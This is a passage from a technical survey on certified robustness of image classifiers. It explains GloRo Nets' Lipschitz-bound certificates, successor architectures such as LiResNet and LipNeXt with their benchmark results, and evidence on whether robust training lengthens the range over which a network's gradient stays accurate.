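MMR and ROLL act on the hidden units around each training input. A GloRo Net, short for "globally robust network", instead uses a global Lipschitz bound, without considering individual regions. It uses the bound to check whether the predicted class's lead is large enough to rule out a change of class within distance ε of the input. Leino and colleagues compute the bound from the weights, add this check to the network as an extra output, and train the network to pass the check as often as possible.

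### Bounding the steepness of a score

If one layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 2, and the next layer by at most 3, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. A bound on the Lipschitz constant of score *i* is therefore the product over all the steps from input to output:

$$K_i = \prod_k \|h^k\|.$$

For a weight matrix and $\ell_2$ distances, the factor is the spectral norm, the most the matrix can multiply the length of any vector. A convolution is linear, so it has a spectral norm too. Adding a constant doesn't change distances, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart, so it counts as a factor of 1.

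The product can be much too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most to the direction the next layer stretches most. Leino and colleagues found the corresponding bound for $\ell_\infty$ distances too loose to be useful, so their results are all for $\ell_2$.

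GloRo Nets estimate spectral norms with the power method. It starts with a random vector *v*, repeatedly replaces it with $W^\top Wv$ (rescaled to keep the numbers manageable), and takes $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ as the estimate. For a matrix that doubles the first of two features and leaves the second unchanged, starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997, approaching the true norm of 2. During training, a few rounds per step are enough because each step can continue from the previous step's vector. After training, the method runs to convergence and the result is stored.

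The estimates approach the norm from below, so stopping early can certify predictions that aren't robust. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) avoids this with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix *M* with $M^\top M$, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the repeated squaring by taking further roots. For the same matrix, its successive estimates are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

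Tobler and colleagues also found errors in the original GloRo code that could make it certify predictions that weren't robust. They wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with a program verifier. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 units, the replacement certified 95.74% of test predictions at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original method. The replacement handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

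### The "cannot certify" output

Let $y_i$ be the score of class *i* at input *x*, and let *j* be the predicted class. A GloRo Net adds one more output, written ⊥:

$$y_\bot = \max_{i\neq j}\,\{\,y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Within distance ε, the predicted class's score can fall by at most $K_j\varepsilon$ and another class's score can rise by at most $K_i\varepsilon$. If $y_\bot$ is the highest output, the network returns ⊥ to show that it can't certify its prediction. For example, if the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and each has a Lipschitz bound of 4, then at ε = 0.2, $y_\bot$ is 3 + (4 + 4) × 0.2 = 4.6, so the network returns the first class. At ε = 0.3, $y_\bot$ is 5.4, so it returns ⊥.

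The proof that every other output is certified is short. The extra output is at least as high as every score except $y_j$, so if the network returns a class, that class must be *j* and $y_j > y_\bot$. Let *x′* be any input within ε of *x*. For every rival *i*,

$$f_i(x') \le y_i + K_i\varepsilon \le y_\bot - K_j\varepsilon < y_j - K_j\varepsilon \le f_j(x'),$$

so *j* still has the highest score at *x′*.

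GloRo is short for "globally robust", a property established by a second theorem. A network built with radius ε/2 gives any two inputs within ε of each other the same class, unless it gives at least one of them ⊥. If it gave them different classes, their midpoint, which lies within ε/2 of both, would have to belong to both classes. A strip of ⊥ at least ε wide therefore separates the classes everywhere. The strip does little harm if it contains few real inputs.

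Adding $K_i$ and $K_j$ assumes that the predicted class falls as fast as it can while the rival rises as fast as it can, which may be impossible. Leino and colleagues therefore bound the difference between the two scores directly. If $w_j$ and $w_i$ are the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix, and $K_{\text{prev}}$ bounds all the earlier layers, then

$$K_{ij} = \|w_j - w_i\|_2\,K_{\text{prev}}$$

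can replace the sum. For rows (3, 4) and (3, 3), the sum of the norms is 9.24, but the norm of the difference is only 1.

With these constants stored, the network's scores give a certified radius for any input:

$$r(x) = \min_{i\neq j}\frac{y_j - y_i}{K_{ij}}.$$

The prediction can't change at any distance below *r* from *x*. The linearised boundary distance $d_D$ has the same numerator, but divides by the gradient norm of the difference at *x* instead of the global bound. Since the gradient norm can't exceed that bound, *r* is never larger than $d_D$. However, *r* can be larger or smaller than the region radius $d_B$.

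### Training with the extra output

The simplest way to train a GloRo Net is to treat ⊥ as one more class that is never the right answer and use ordinary cross-entropy. A correct prediction still has a high loss if the network can't certify it. Training can lower the loss by increasing the predicted class's lead or by reducing the layer norms. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten doesn't help certify an input, because it multiplies both the lead and $K_{ij}$ by ten.

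Leino and colleagues often got better results from a loss modelled on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that treats accuracy and robustness as separate goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar f^{\varepsilon}(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big).$$

Here $\bar f^\varepsilon$ is the network with the extra output, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises the difference the extra output makes, whatever the true label is, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The original TRADES uses an attack to estimate its robustness term, whereas the GloRo version uses the Lipschitz bound.

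Lipschitz margin training had already used global bounds in 2018. It added $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon K$ to the score of every wrong class, which penalised even classes whose scores were far below the top score. Its published VRA on CIFAR-10 was 38.1% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, compared with 58.4% for GloRo.

### What a global bound can certify in principle

A local Lipschitz bound is enough to certify a prediction at *x*. It can be much smaller than a global bound, but it must be calculated separately for every input. Consider the one-input network $f(x) = x + 99\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which predicts "yes" if the output is positive. Its slope is 1 up to *x* = 1 and 100 beyond. At *x* = 0.5, a local bound certifies the prediction at any radius below 0.5, but the global bound certifies it only below 0.005. The steep part doesn't affect this prediction, and the function $g(x) = x$, which has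 no steep part, makes the same predictions as *f*.

Leino and colleagues prove that such a replacement always exists for a finite set of points. Let *f* be a two-class classifier, and suppose a local Lipschitz bound certifies its predictions at radius ε for every point in a finite set *S*. Then some function *g* makes the same predictions on *S*, and its global Lipschitz constant certifies all of them at the same radius. The proof constructs *g* in four steps:

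1. Any two points of *S* with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would have to belong to both classes.
2. Divide the input space into cells, one for each point of *S*, so that every input belongs to the cell of its nearest point. Let *B* be the set of walls between cells whose points have different predictions.
3. Let *d*(*x*) be the distance from *x* to *B*, and set *g*(*x*) to *d*(*x*)/ε on one side and −*d*(*x*)/ε on the other. Moving a certain distance can't change the distance to *B* by more than that, so the Lipschitz constant of *g* is at most 1/ε.
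4. Each wall in *B* is equally far from two points that are more than 2ε apart, and no other point of *S* is closer to it. Every point of *S* is therefore more than ε from *B*, which makes |*g*| greater than 1 there, enough for a certificate at radius ε.

(The printed proof uses a separation of only ε in the last step, but the first step supplies the 2ε that it needs.)

The function *g* in the theorem is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest point in *S*. It agrees with *f* on *S* but may disagree elsewhere, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy on new inputs. It also doesn't show that training will find such a function, or that the product of layer norms will be close to the function's true Lipschitz constant. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, adds that this kind of certification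 must fail on some robust inputs if the network is piecewise linear.

### Why MinMax replaced ReLU

The product of the layer norms can overestimate a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant, because inactive ReLUs output zero and the network may be less steep than the norms allow. For example, a ReLU network can compute |*x*| as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The Lipschitz constant of |*x*| is 1, but both weight matrices have norm √2, so the bound is 2 and the certified radius is half what the true constant would give.

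MinMax takes two units at a time and outputs the larger value, then the smaller. Given *x* and −*x*, it returns |*x*| and −|*x*|, and half the difference between them is |*x*|. The weight matrices now have norms √2 and 1/√2, so the bound is exactly 1. Sorting only rearranges the values, so a gradient keeps its length as it passes back through the activation.

The problem extends beyond this example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that plain ReLU networks with norm-limited layers can't represent the absolute value without losing gradient length. Networks that use GroupSort, a family of sorting activations that includes MinMax, can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function, although the proof uses $\ell_\infty$ geometry. A 2025 theorem shows that ReLU networks can do the same if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.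 So ReLU is a poor choice for a plain stack of layers, but not for every Lipschitz-bounded network.

MinMax gave Leino and colleagues higher VRA on every benchmark:

| Images | $\ell_2$ radius | Best ReLU GloRo Net | MinMax GloRo Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 51.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 15.6% | 22.4% |

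Tiny-ImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes. The researchers tuned the two kinds of network separately, so the activation may not account for the whole difference.

A MinMax network is still piecewise linear, but its regions end where two paired values tie, not where a single value reaches zero. The formula for the region radius therefore uses the difference between the paired values $a$ and $b$ in place of $z_j$, which gives $|a - b|/\|\nabla a - \nabla b\|_q$ for each pair. Code that looks for sign changes in individual units would give the wrong answer.

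### Results and costs in 2021

Leino and colleagues mainly compared GloRo Nets with two deterministic methods. KW uses linear programming to bound the worst-case loss, and BCP uses local Lipschitz bounds.

| Images and $\ell_2$ radius | GloRo clean accuracy | GloRo accuracy under attack | GloRo VRA | KW VRA | BCP VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 84.7% |
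| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | out of memory | 20.1% |

At radius 0.3 on MNIST, MMR's published figure was 93.6%. On CIFAR-10, two methods that build layers from orthogonal matrices did slightly better than GloRo, with 58.7% and 59.1%. These figures come from different papers, with different architectures and training data, so gaps of a percentage point or less mean little.

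The radius of 36/255 is small. It allows one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 levels out of 255, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only about 0.65 of a level.

GloRo's advantage in cost was clearer. These are the figures for CIFAR-10, where certification covers all 10,000 test images:

| Method | Seconds per training epoch | Epochs | Training memory per image | Time to certify |
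|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 6.9 | 800 | 3.6 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| BCP | 47.5 | 200 | 12.7 MB | 5.8 seconds |
| KW | 516.8 | 60 | 100.9 MB | 42 minutes |

Training took about an hour and a half in total for GloRo, more than two and a half hours for BCP, and over eight and a half hours for KW, which ran on a different graphics card.

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input, had a higher VRA of 64.2% on CIFAR-10. But it took over ten hours to certify the test set, and its guarantee is statistical, typically with a 0.1% chance of certifying a prediction wrongly.

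Training also made the global bound usable. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the product of layer norms gave a Lipschitz bound of about 12 million, so certifying a prediction at a radius of 36/255 would require the top class to lead by about 1.7 million. For the GloRo Net, the bound was 15.8 and the required lead was about 2.2.

This bound was still loose. Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs between which the scores changed fastest and found a slope of 11.0, so the true constant lies between 11.0 and 15.8. They estimate that VRA would rise from 58% to 64% if the constant were 11.0 and this could be proved. Near individual test images, the steepest slope they found averaged only 3.7. A GloRo Net is therefore far from the ideal function in the theorem, whose slope is the same everywhere.

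### Successors and the best results in 2025 and 2026

The first GloRo Nets were small, with about two million parameters on CIFAR-10, and making them deeper didn't help. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the problem to residual connections. If a block computes $x + g(x)$ and *g* has Lipschitz constant $K_g$, the usual bound for the block is $1 + K_g$. For $g(x) = -0.5x$, the bound is 1.5, although the block halves every distance. The paper's architecture, LiResNet, makes *g* a single convolution. The whole block is then linear, so the power method can find its norm directly. Non-linear activations come between blocks.

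They also changed the loss. The ⊥ output pushes back only the closest rival at each step, and with many classes a different rival may be closest the next time. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the closest rival changed between epochs for more than 30% of training images. The new loss, EMMA, handicaps the true class against every rival at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EMMA}} = -\log\frac{\exp f_y(x)}{\sum_i\exp\big(f_i(x) + \tilde\varepsilon_iK_{yi}\big)}.$$

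The radius $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the largest at which the network can currently certify class *y* against class *i*, limited to between 0 and ε. If an image is misclassified, the radius is 0 for the classes that score above the true one, so training against those classes is ordinary training. The radius increases only as the network becomes able to certify larger ones. EMMA raised LiResNet's VRA from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

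With both changes, Hu and colleagues reported the first deterministic VRA on ImageNet, 35.0%, and could certify all 50,000 validation images in under a minute. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) raised this VRA by 3.3 points with an improved model and training images from a generative model.

The highest deterministic results now appear to be those of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their network keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its norm is exactly 1. The network moves information across an image by shifting some of its channels by one position, which also preserves length. It still uses the EMMA loss. All the figures below are VRA at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255:

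| Network | Year | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 2021 | 58.4% | – | – |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 66.9% | 70.1% | 35.0% |
| Improved LiResNet | 2023 | 69.8% | 78.1% | 38.3% (with synthetic images) |
| BRONet | 2025 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 40.7% (with synthetic images) |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 73.2% | 81.7% | 41.2% |

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 comes from extra training images. The network behind the ImageNet result has two billion parameters and a clean accuracy of 57.0%. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt network reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 14.2% for LiResNet.

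LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the units and leaves the rest unchanged. When that share is one half, β-Abs is equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation before and after. β-Abs changes slope only where a unit's value is zero, so the original formula for the region radius applies again, with the minimum taken over only the units that take an absolute value.

A global Lipschitz bound cannot certify a standard transformer, because attention multiplies quantities that both grow with the input and so has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Replacements for standard attention with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

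### The certificate on the two-unit network

The two-unit network used earlier, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.2) - 1$, is small enough that we can compare the certificate with exact distances. Its first weight matrix is the identity, with norm 1, and its output weights are (1, −4), with norm √17 ≈ 4.123, so the Lipschitz bound is √17. This bound is exact because the gradient has that length wherever both units are on. The network has a single score and a threshold at zero, so the certified radius at $x$ is $|f(x)|/\sqrt{17}$.

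| Input | Output | Certified radius | Region radius $d_B$ | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.243 | 0.2 | 0.437 |
| (−0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−1.3, 0.25) | −0.5 | 0.121 | 0.05 | 0.304 |

At the origin, the certificate extends past the edge of the region. If $x_2$ rises to 0.24, the class is still guaranteed, but the gradient has changed from (1, 0) to (1, −4). At (−0.9, 0), the gradient stays exact out to about eight times the certified radius. A certified radius therefore can't be used as an estimate of the region radius, even a cautious one.

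The GloRo loss contains no term for region size. Suppose the second unit switches at $x_2 = t$ instead of 0.2, for any *t* > 0. The output at the origin is still 1 and the bound is still √17, so a training example at the origin has the same loss for every *t*. But with *t* = 0.01, the region radius falls to 0.01. The true distance to the decision boundary shrinks to 0.252, and it approaches the certified radius of 0.243 as *t* goes to zero. In this network, the certified radius at the origin equals the distance to the boundary in the worst case, where the steepest region begins at the input.

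Training can, however, reduce the jump in the gradient at the edge of a region. If the output weight changes from −4 to −1, the bound falls to √2 and the certified radius at the origin rises to 0.707. The true distance to the boundary is now 0.849. The region radius is still 0.2, because the hidden units haven't changed, but the jump at the edge falls from 4 to 1.

Whether this makes the gradient a better explanation depends on the distance. If $x_2$ rises to 0.243, the gradient from the origin overestimates the output by 0.17 in the original network and by 0.04 in the new one. But the new certificate extends to 0.707, where the error reaches 0.51, about half of the original output.

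## Does a more robust network stay linear over a longer distance?

A network's gradient is exact within the region radius $d_B$ and is still a good approximation over a longer distance. People commonly claim that robust training makes linear regions larger, but they are confusing these two distances and grouping together different training methods. MMR and ROLL penalise nearby region edges, whereas adversarial training and most certified training are designed only to make predictions stable, so any effect they have on regions is a side effect.

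The evidence is mixed. Some certified training methods fix the state of nearly all hidden units around each input. Adversarial training makes the loss closer to linear, but in one large family of models it didn't lengthen the distance over which the gradient is accurate in relative terms. There is an argument that the linear regions of GloRo Nets must be small in some places, but little evidence about their actual size.

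### Units that stay fixed after certified training

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built an exact verifier for ReLU networks. Before the main search, it tries to prove that each unit is stable, meaning it can't switch between active and inactive within the ball of allowed perturbations. It starts with interval arithmetic and uses slower linear programming only for units still undecided. Any units left after that are "possibly unstable", and if there are none, the whole ball lies in one linear region.

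These are the average counts per test image for MNIST classifiers at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1:

| Training | Network | Hidden units | Possibly unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (linear programming) | Large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 0.6% |
| Certified (linear programming) | Small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 2.5% |
| Adversarial | Small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 | 11.4% |
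| Adversarial | Two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 13.8% |
| Certified (semidefinite) | One hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 59.5% |

The two small convolutional networks have the same design, but certified training left fewer than a quarter as many units undecided as adversarial training did. Tjeng and colleagues believe that training for robustness makes units more stable. But they give no counts for an ordinarily trained network, and their adversarially trained networks also had a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The table therefore doesn't show how much either method improves on ordinary training.

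The linear-programming method should fix units because it minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, and units that might switch loosen that bound. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the method allows any output between the ReLU's true output and the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. At an input of zero, the true output is 0, but the method allows anything up to $-ul/(u - l)$, which is 0.5 for $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. A unit that can't switch has no such gap, so training can lower the bound by moving switching points out of the ball.

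The semidefinite method instead bounds how steep the network can be under any activation pattern, so fixing a unit near a particular input does not tighten the bound. The network trained with this method has a single hidden layer, for which interval bounds are exact. Nearly 300 of its 500 units therefore switch somewhere in a typical ball, despite the certified training.

The effect of the linear-programming method depends closely on the training radius. For the small convolutional network trained at a radius of 0.1, the number of undecided units rose sharply once the ball's radius passed 0.102. The semidefinite network and the two-layer adversarial network showed no such jump. Training the small convolutional design for a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.1 raised the number of undecided units only from 121 to 173, although the ball was four times as wide. But test error rose from 1.89% to 26.13%.

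Even 121 undecided units could leave up to $2^{121}$ regions in the ball, by the bound that Zhu and colleagues use. The averages also don't give the number of images with no undecided units, and that number can't be inferred from fast verification. The solver settled the small certified network's prediction on over 95% of images without branching on any unit, so a proof can be easy even when the ball contains several regions.

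Sotoudeh and Thakur compared robustly trained networks with ordinary ones by counting the exact linear pieces along lines through the input space. They found up to five times fewer pieces in networks trained with projected gradient descent or, especially, with DiffAI, a certified training method. They concluded that these networks are flatter around inputs. When a line has a fifth as many pieces, the average piece is five times as long. But $d_B$ depends on the nearest edge in any direction, not just along one line. Gamba and colleagues also found that the number of pieces is a poor guide to how much a function bends.

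### Penalties on curvature and non-linearity

Other work measures linearity over the distances that attacks use, regardless of how many regions lie in between. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) studied the curvature of the loss $\ell(x)$ as a function of the input. They compared the gradients of the loss at two points a finite distance *h* apart, because the class scores have no curvature inside a linear region and an ordinary second derivative would miss the changes between regions.

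Fine-tuning an ordinarily trained 18-layer network with a few epochs of adversarial training greatly reduced this curvature. Attacks on CIFAR-10 images also showed the change. If the loss were exactly linear, a one-step attack would find the worst perturbation, so a small gap between one-step and many-step attacks suggests that the loss is close to linear at the scale of the perturbations. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

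To test whether low curvature causes robustness, the researchers penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x + hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\big\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\operatorname{sign}\nabla\ell(x)}{\|\operatorname{sign}\nabla\ell(x)\|_2}.$$

The direction *z* matters because curvature is concentrated in a few directions, and the gradient points close to those with the highest curvature. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, the network had 36.3% accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Lower curvature therefore accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, but perhaps not all.

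Their theory gives the reason. Suppose the loss is quadratic near *x*, with gradient *g* and largest curvature ν, and must rise by *c* before the class changes. The smallest perturbation *r* that changes the class then satisfies

$$\|r\|_2 \ge \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $\|g\|_2 = c = 1$, the bound is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near 0, 0.5 when ν = 4 and about 0.33 when ν = 12. So low curvature helps robustness. But a smaller gradient or a larger *c* also raises the bound, so robustness doesn't imply low curvature.

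Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error of the linear prediction anywhere in the ball:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

By the triangle inequality, no perturbation in the ball can change the loss by more than $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$. Their penalty, the local linearity regularizer (LLR), adds both parts to the usual loss:

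$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta^*\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation with the largest error. Finding it requires a search like that of an attack, but two steps were enough on ImageNet, where the adversarially trained comparison used 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36.

| Images and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
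|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| | LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| | LLR | 72.70% | 47.00% |

At 16/255 on ImageNet the advantage disappeared, with about 6% accuracy under attack for both methods and lower clean accuracy for LLR.

Qin and colleagues also found that adversarial training can make the loss much less linear if the attack used in training is weak. With an attack of only one or two steps, γ was around 10 and a strong attack reduced accuracy to zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy under a strong attack was about 46%. The networks trained with weak attacks had learned a jagged loss that made those attacks ineffective. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the same kind of linear-prediction error to prevent catastrophic overfitting,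 a sudden loss of robustness to strong attacks during fast adversarial training.

These results are about the loss, but an explanation is usually about a class score, and one can be nearly linear where the other is not. Suppose a two-class network has score *s* for the correct class and loss $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. If *s* zigzags between 20 and 30 near an input, the loss never exceeds about two billionths, so γ is almost zero even though the score's gradient keeps reversing. Conversely, an exactly linear score gives a curved loss. LLR networks also have no exact linear regions, because Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it.

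Another problem is that γ measures absolute error. Dividing every class score by ten makes the errors of their linear predictions ten times smaller, but the network still bends in the same places. The error relative to the size of the gradient is more informative for someone who wants to know which features matter most.

### How far image encoders follow their gradients

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured this relative error in image encoders. An encoder Φ turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, its embedding, from which a classifier's last layer can compute class scores. The Jacobian *J* contains the derivatives of the embedding with respect to every pixel value. If the image moves a distance η in direction *u*, the predicted change in the embedding is $\eta Ju$. The actual change is $\Delta_\eta(u) = \Phi(x + \eta u) - \Phi(x)$.

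They compare the two in length and in direction, averaging over *u*:

$$r_\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_\eta(u)\|_2^2/\eta^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Ju\|_2^2}, \qquad c_\eta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Delta_\eta(u)\cdot Ju}{\|\Delta_\eta(u)\|_2\,\|Ju\|_2}\right].$$

Both are 1 when the prediction is perfect. The departure scale is the smallest η at which either leaves a tolerance τ:

$$\eta^*_\tau = \inf\Big\{\eta > 0 : r_\eta \notin \big[1 - \tau,\ \tfrac{1}{1-\tau}\big]\ \text{ or }\ c_\eta < 1 - \tau\Big\}.$$

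With τ = 10%, the encoder departs when the typical length of its response is off by more than about 5%, or its direction by more than about 26 degrees. The researchers report distances in grey levels. One grey level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. For their 224 by 224 images, one grey level equals an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.52 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

They tested seven encoders: three supervised (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16), two trained without labels (DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-T) and two trained on images with captions (CLIP and SigLIP 2). For each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, they drew 2,048 random directions and tried 17 distances from 0.0066 to 66 grey levels.

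The median departure scale ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2, with the supervised encoders between 0.12 and 0.16. Storing an image with 8 bits per colour causes a rounding error of about 0.29 grey levels, so for most of these images the gradient is accurate only for changes smaller than the rounding error. Even with a tolerance of 50%, the medians ranged only from 0.17 to 1.23 grey levels. Restricting the changes to smooth, low-frequency patterns didn't increase the departure scale much. In the direction to which the embedding is most sensitive, four of the seven encoders had a median at or below the smallest distance tested.

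Common methods take much larger steps. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps moves a typical image by 2.6 grey levels per step. DeepFool, an attack, makes a linear approximation of the classifier and steps just past the nearest class boundary of that approximation. If the network were linear over that distance, the first step would always change the class. In four ImageNet classifiers, the first step changed the class for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images.

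Ordinary training can shorten the linear range. ConvNeXt-T's median departure scale fell from 13.2 grey levels with random starting weights to 0.12 after training. A long range isn't a sign of a good model. An 18-layer network that memorised randomly shuffled CIFAR-10 labels stayed linear 2.5 times as far as one trained on the true labels, but its test accuracy was 10.5%, about chance.

The researchers then measured adversarially trained encoders:

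| Encoder | Perturbations in training | Median departure scale (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.23 |
| | $\ell_2$, from 0.03 to 5 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 0.46 |
| | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 0.43 |
| | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.38 |
| | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt-T | None | 0.13 |
| | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.42 |
| ViT-S/16 | None | 0.23 |
| | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.77 |

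In the $\ell_2$ family, the departure scale barely changed as the training radius grew more than a hundredfold, but the gradient shrank. The mean squared length of the linear prediction, $\mathbb{E}\,\|Ju\|_2^2$, fell by a factor of about 1,700, so a typical predicted change became about 41 times shorter. Szymkowiak and colleagues conclude that adversarial training shrinks the linear prediction without extending the range over which it holds.

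At larger distances, the relative error was worse with adversarial training. The peak of the median $r_\eta$ rose from 2.6 without adversarial training to 658 at the largest radius, where the embedding moved about 26 times as far as the gradient predicted. This peak occurred at 37 grey levels, where the image is very noisy. The network is nearly flat close to the image and much steeper farther away. Patel and Montúfar mention a similar pattern in other experiments, where networks that lost regions near the data late in training became nearly piecewise constant.

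The $\ell_\infty$ results fit this conclusion less well. Adversarial training made the linear range roughly two to three times as long in all three encoders at radii up to 4/255, but shortened it by more than half at 8/255. The strength of the perturbations doesn't explain the difference between the norms. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 1/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.52, which lies between the $\ell_2$ radii of 1 and 3, yet the departure scale was twice as long at 1/255 as at either of those radii. In every case the median stayed below one grey level, although these networks were trained with maximum changes of one to eight grey levels per colour value.

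In a ReLU network such as ResNet-50, the response matches the linear prediction exactly until the first region edge, so $d_B$ can't exceed the departure scale. For the network trained with the largest $\ell_2$ radius, 5, the median departure scale was 0.22 grey levels, or 0.33 in $\ell_2$ distance. At least half of the images therefore have a region radius of at most a fifteenth of the training radius.

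These results have two main limitations. The measurements average over random directions and cover the whole embedding, so the score of one class might stay linear over a longer or shorter distance when a particular feature changes. Also, none of the encoders had certified training, so the results don't contradict the high share of fixed units that Tjeng and colleagues found.

### Why a tight Lipschitz certificate can need small regions

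GloRo Nets are certified networks, but their training doesn't directly encourage hidden units to stay in the same state. Leino gives a reason to expect units to change state in some places. In a piecewise linear network, the inputs whose lead is just large enough for a Lipschitz certificate at radius ε form a surface made of flat pieces. But the inputs at distance exactly ε from a decision boundary form a curve where the nearest boundary point is a corner. Flat pieces can't match a curve exactly, so the certificate must reject some robust inputs.

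If there are two features and one class occupies the quadrant where both are negative, the decision boundary is the set where $\max(x_1, x_2) = 0$, which has a 90-degree corner at the origin. A MinMax network with two hidden units can produce this boundary by giving one class the score 0 and the other the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so an input in the positive quadrant is certified within radius ε only if $\max(x_1, x_2) \ge \varepsilon$. The point (0.9ε, 0.9ε) is not certified, although it is 1.27ε from the boundary.

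The problem grows with dimension. If *d* perpendicular half-spaces meet at a corner, the certificate rejects a whole cube of width ε opposite the corner, but only the points within ε of the corner are unsafe. They fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. The farthest rejected point is $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ from the boundary.

More linear pieces can round off the corner. Leino generated two classes of points at least ε from such a boundary, with one class curving around the corner, and trained GloRo Nets with one hidden layer on them at ε = 0.5. With 2 units, the network learned a boundary with a blunter corner. With 20 units, it certified more points than the hand-built network, but not all of them. Near-perfect certification required 200 units, 100 times as many as are needed to represent the boundary. Leino warns that extrapolating from this toy problem to real networks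 is difficult.

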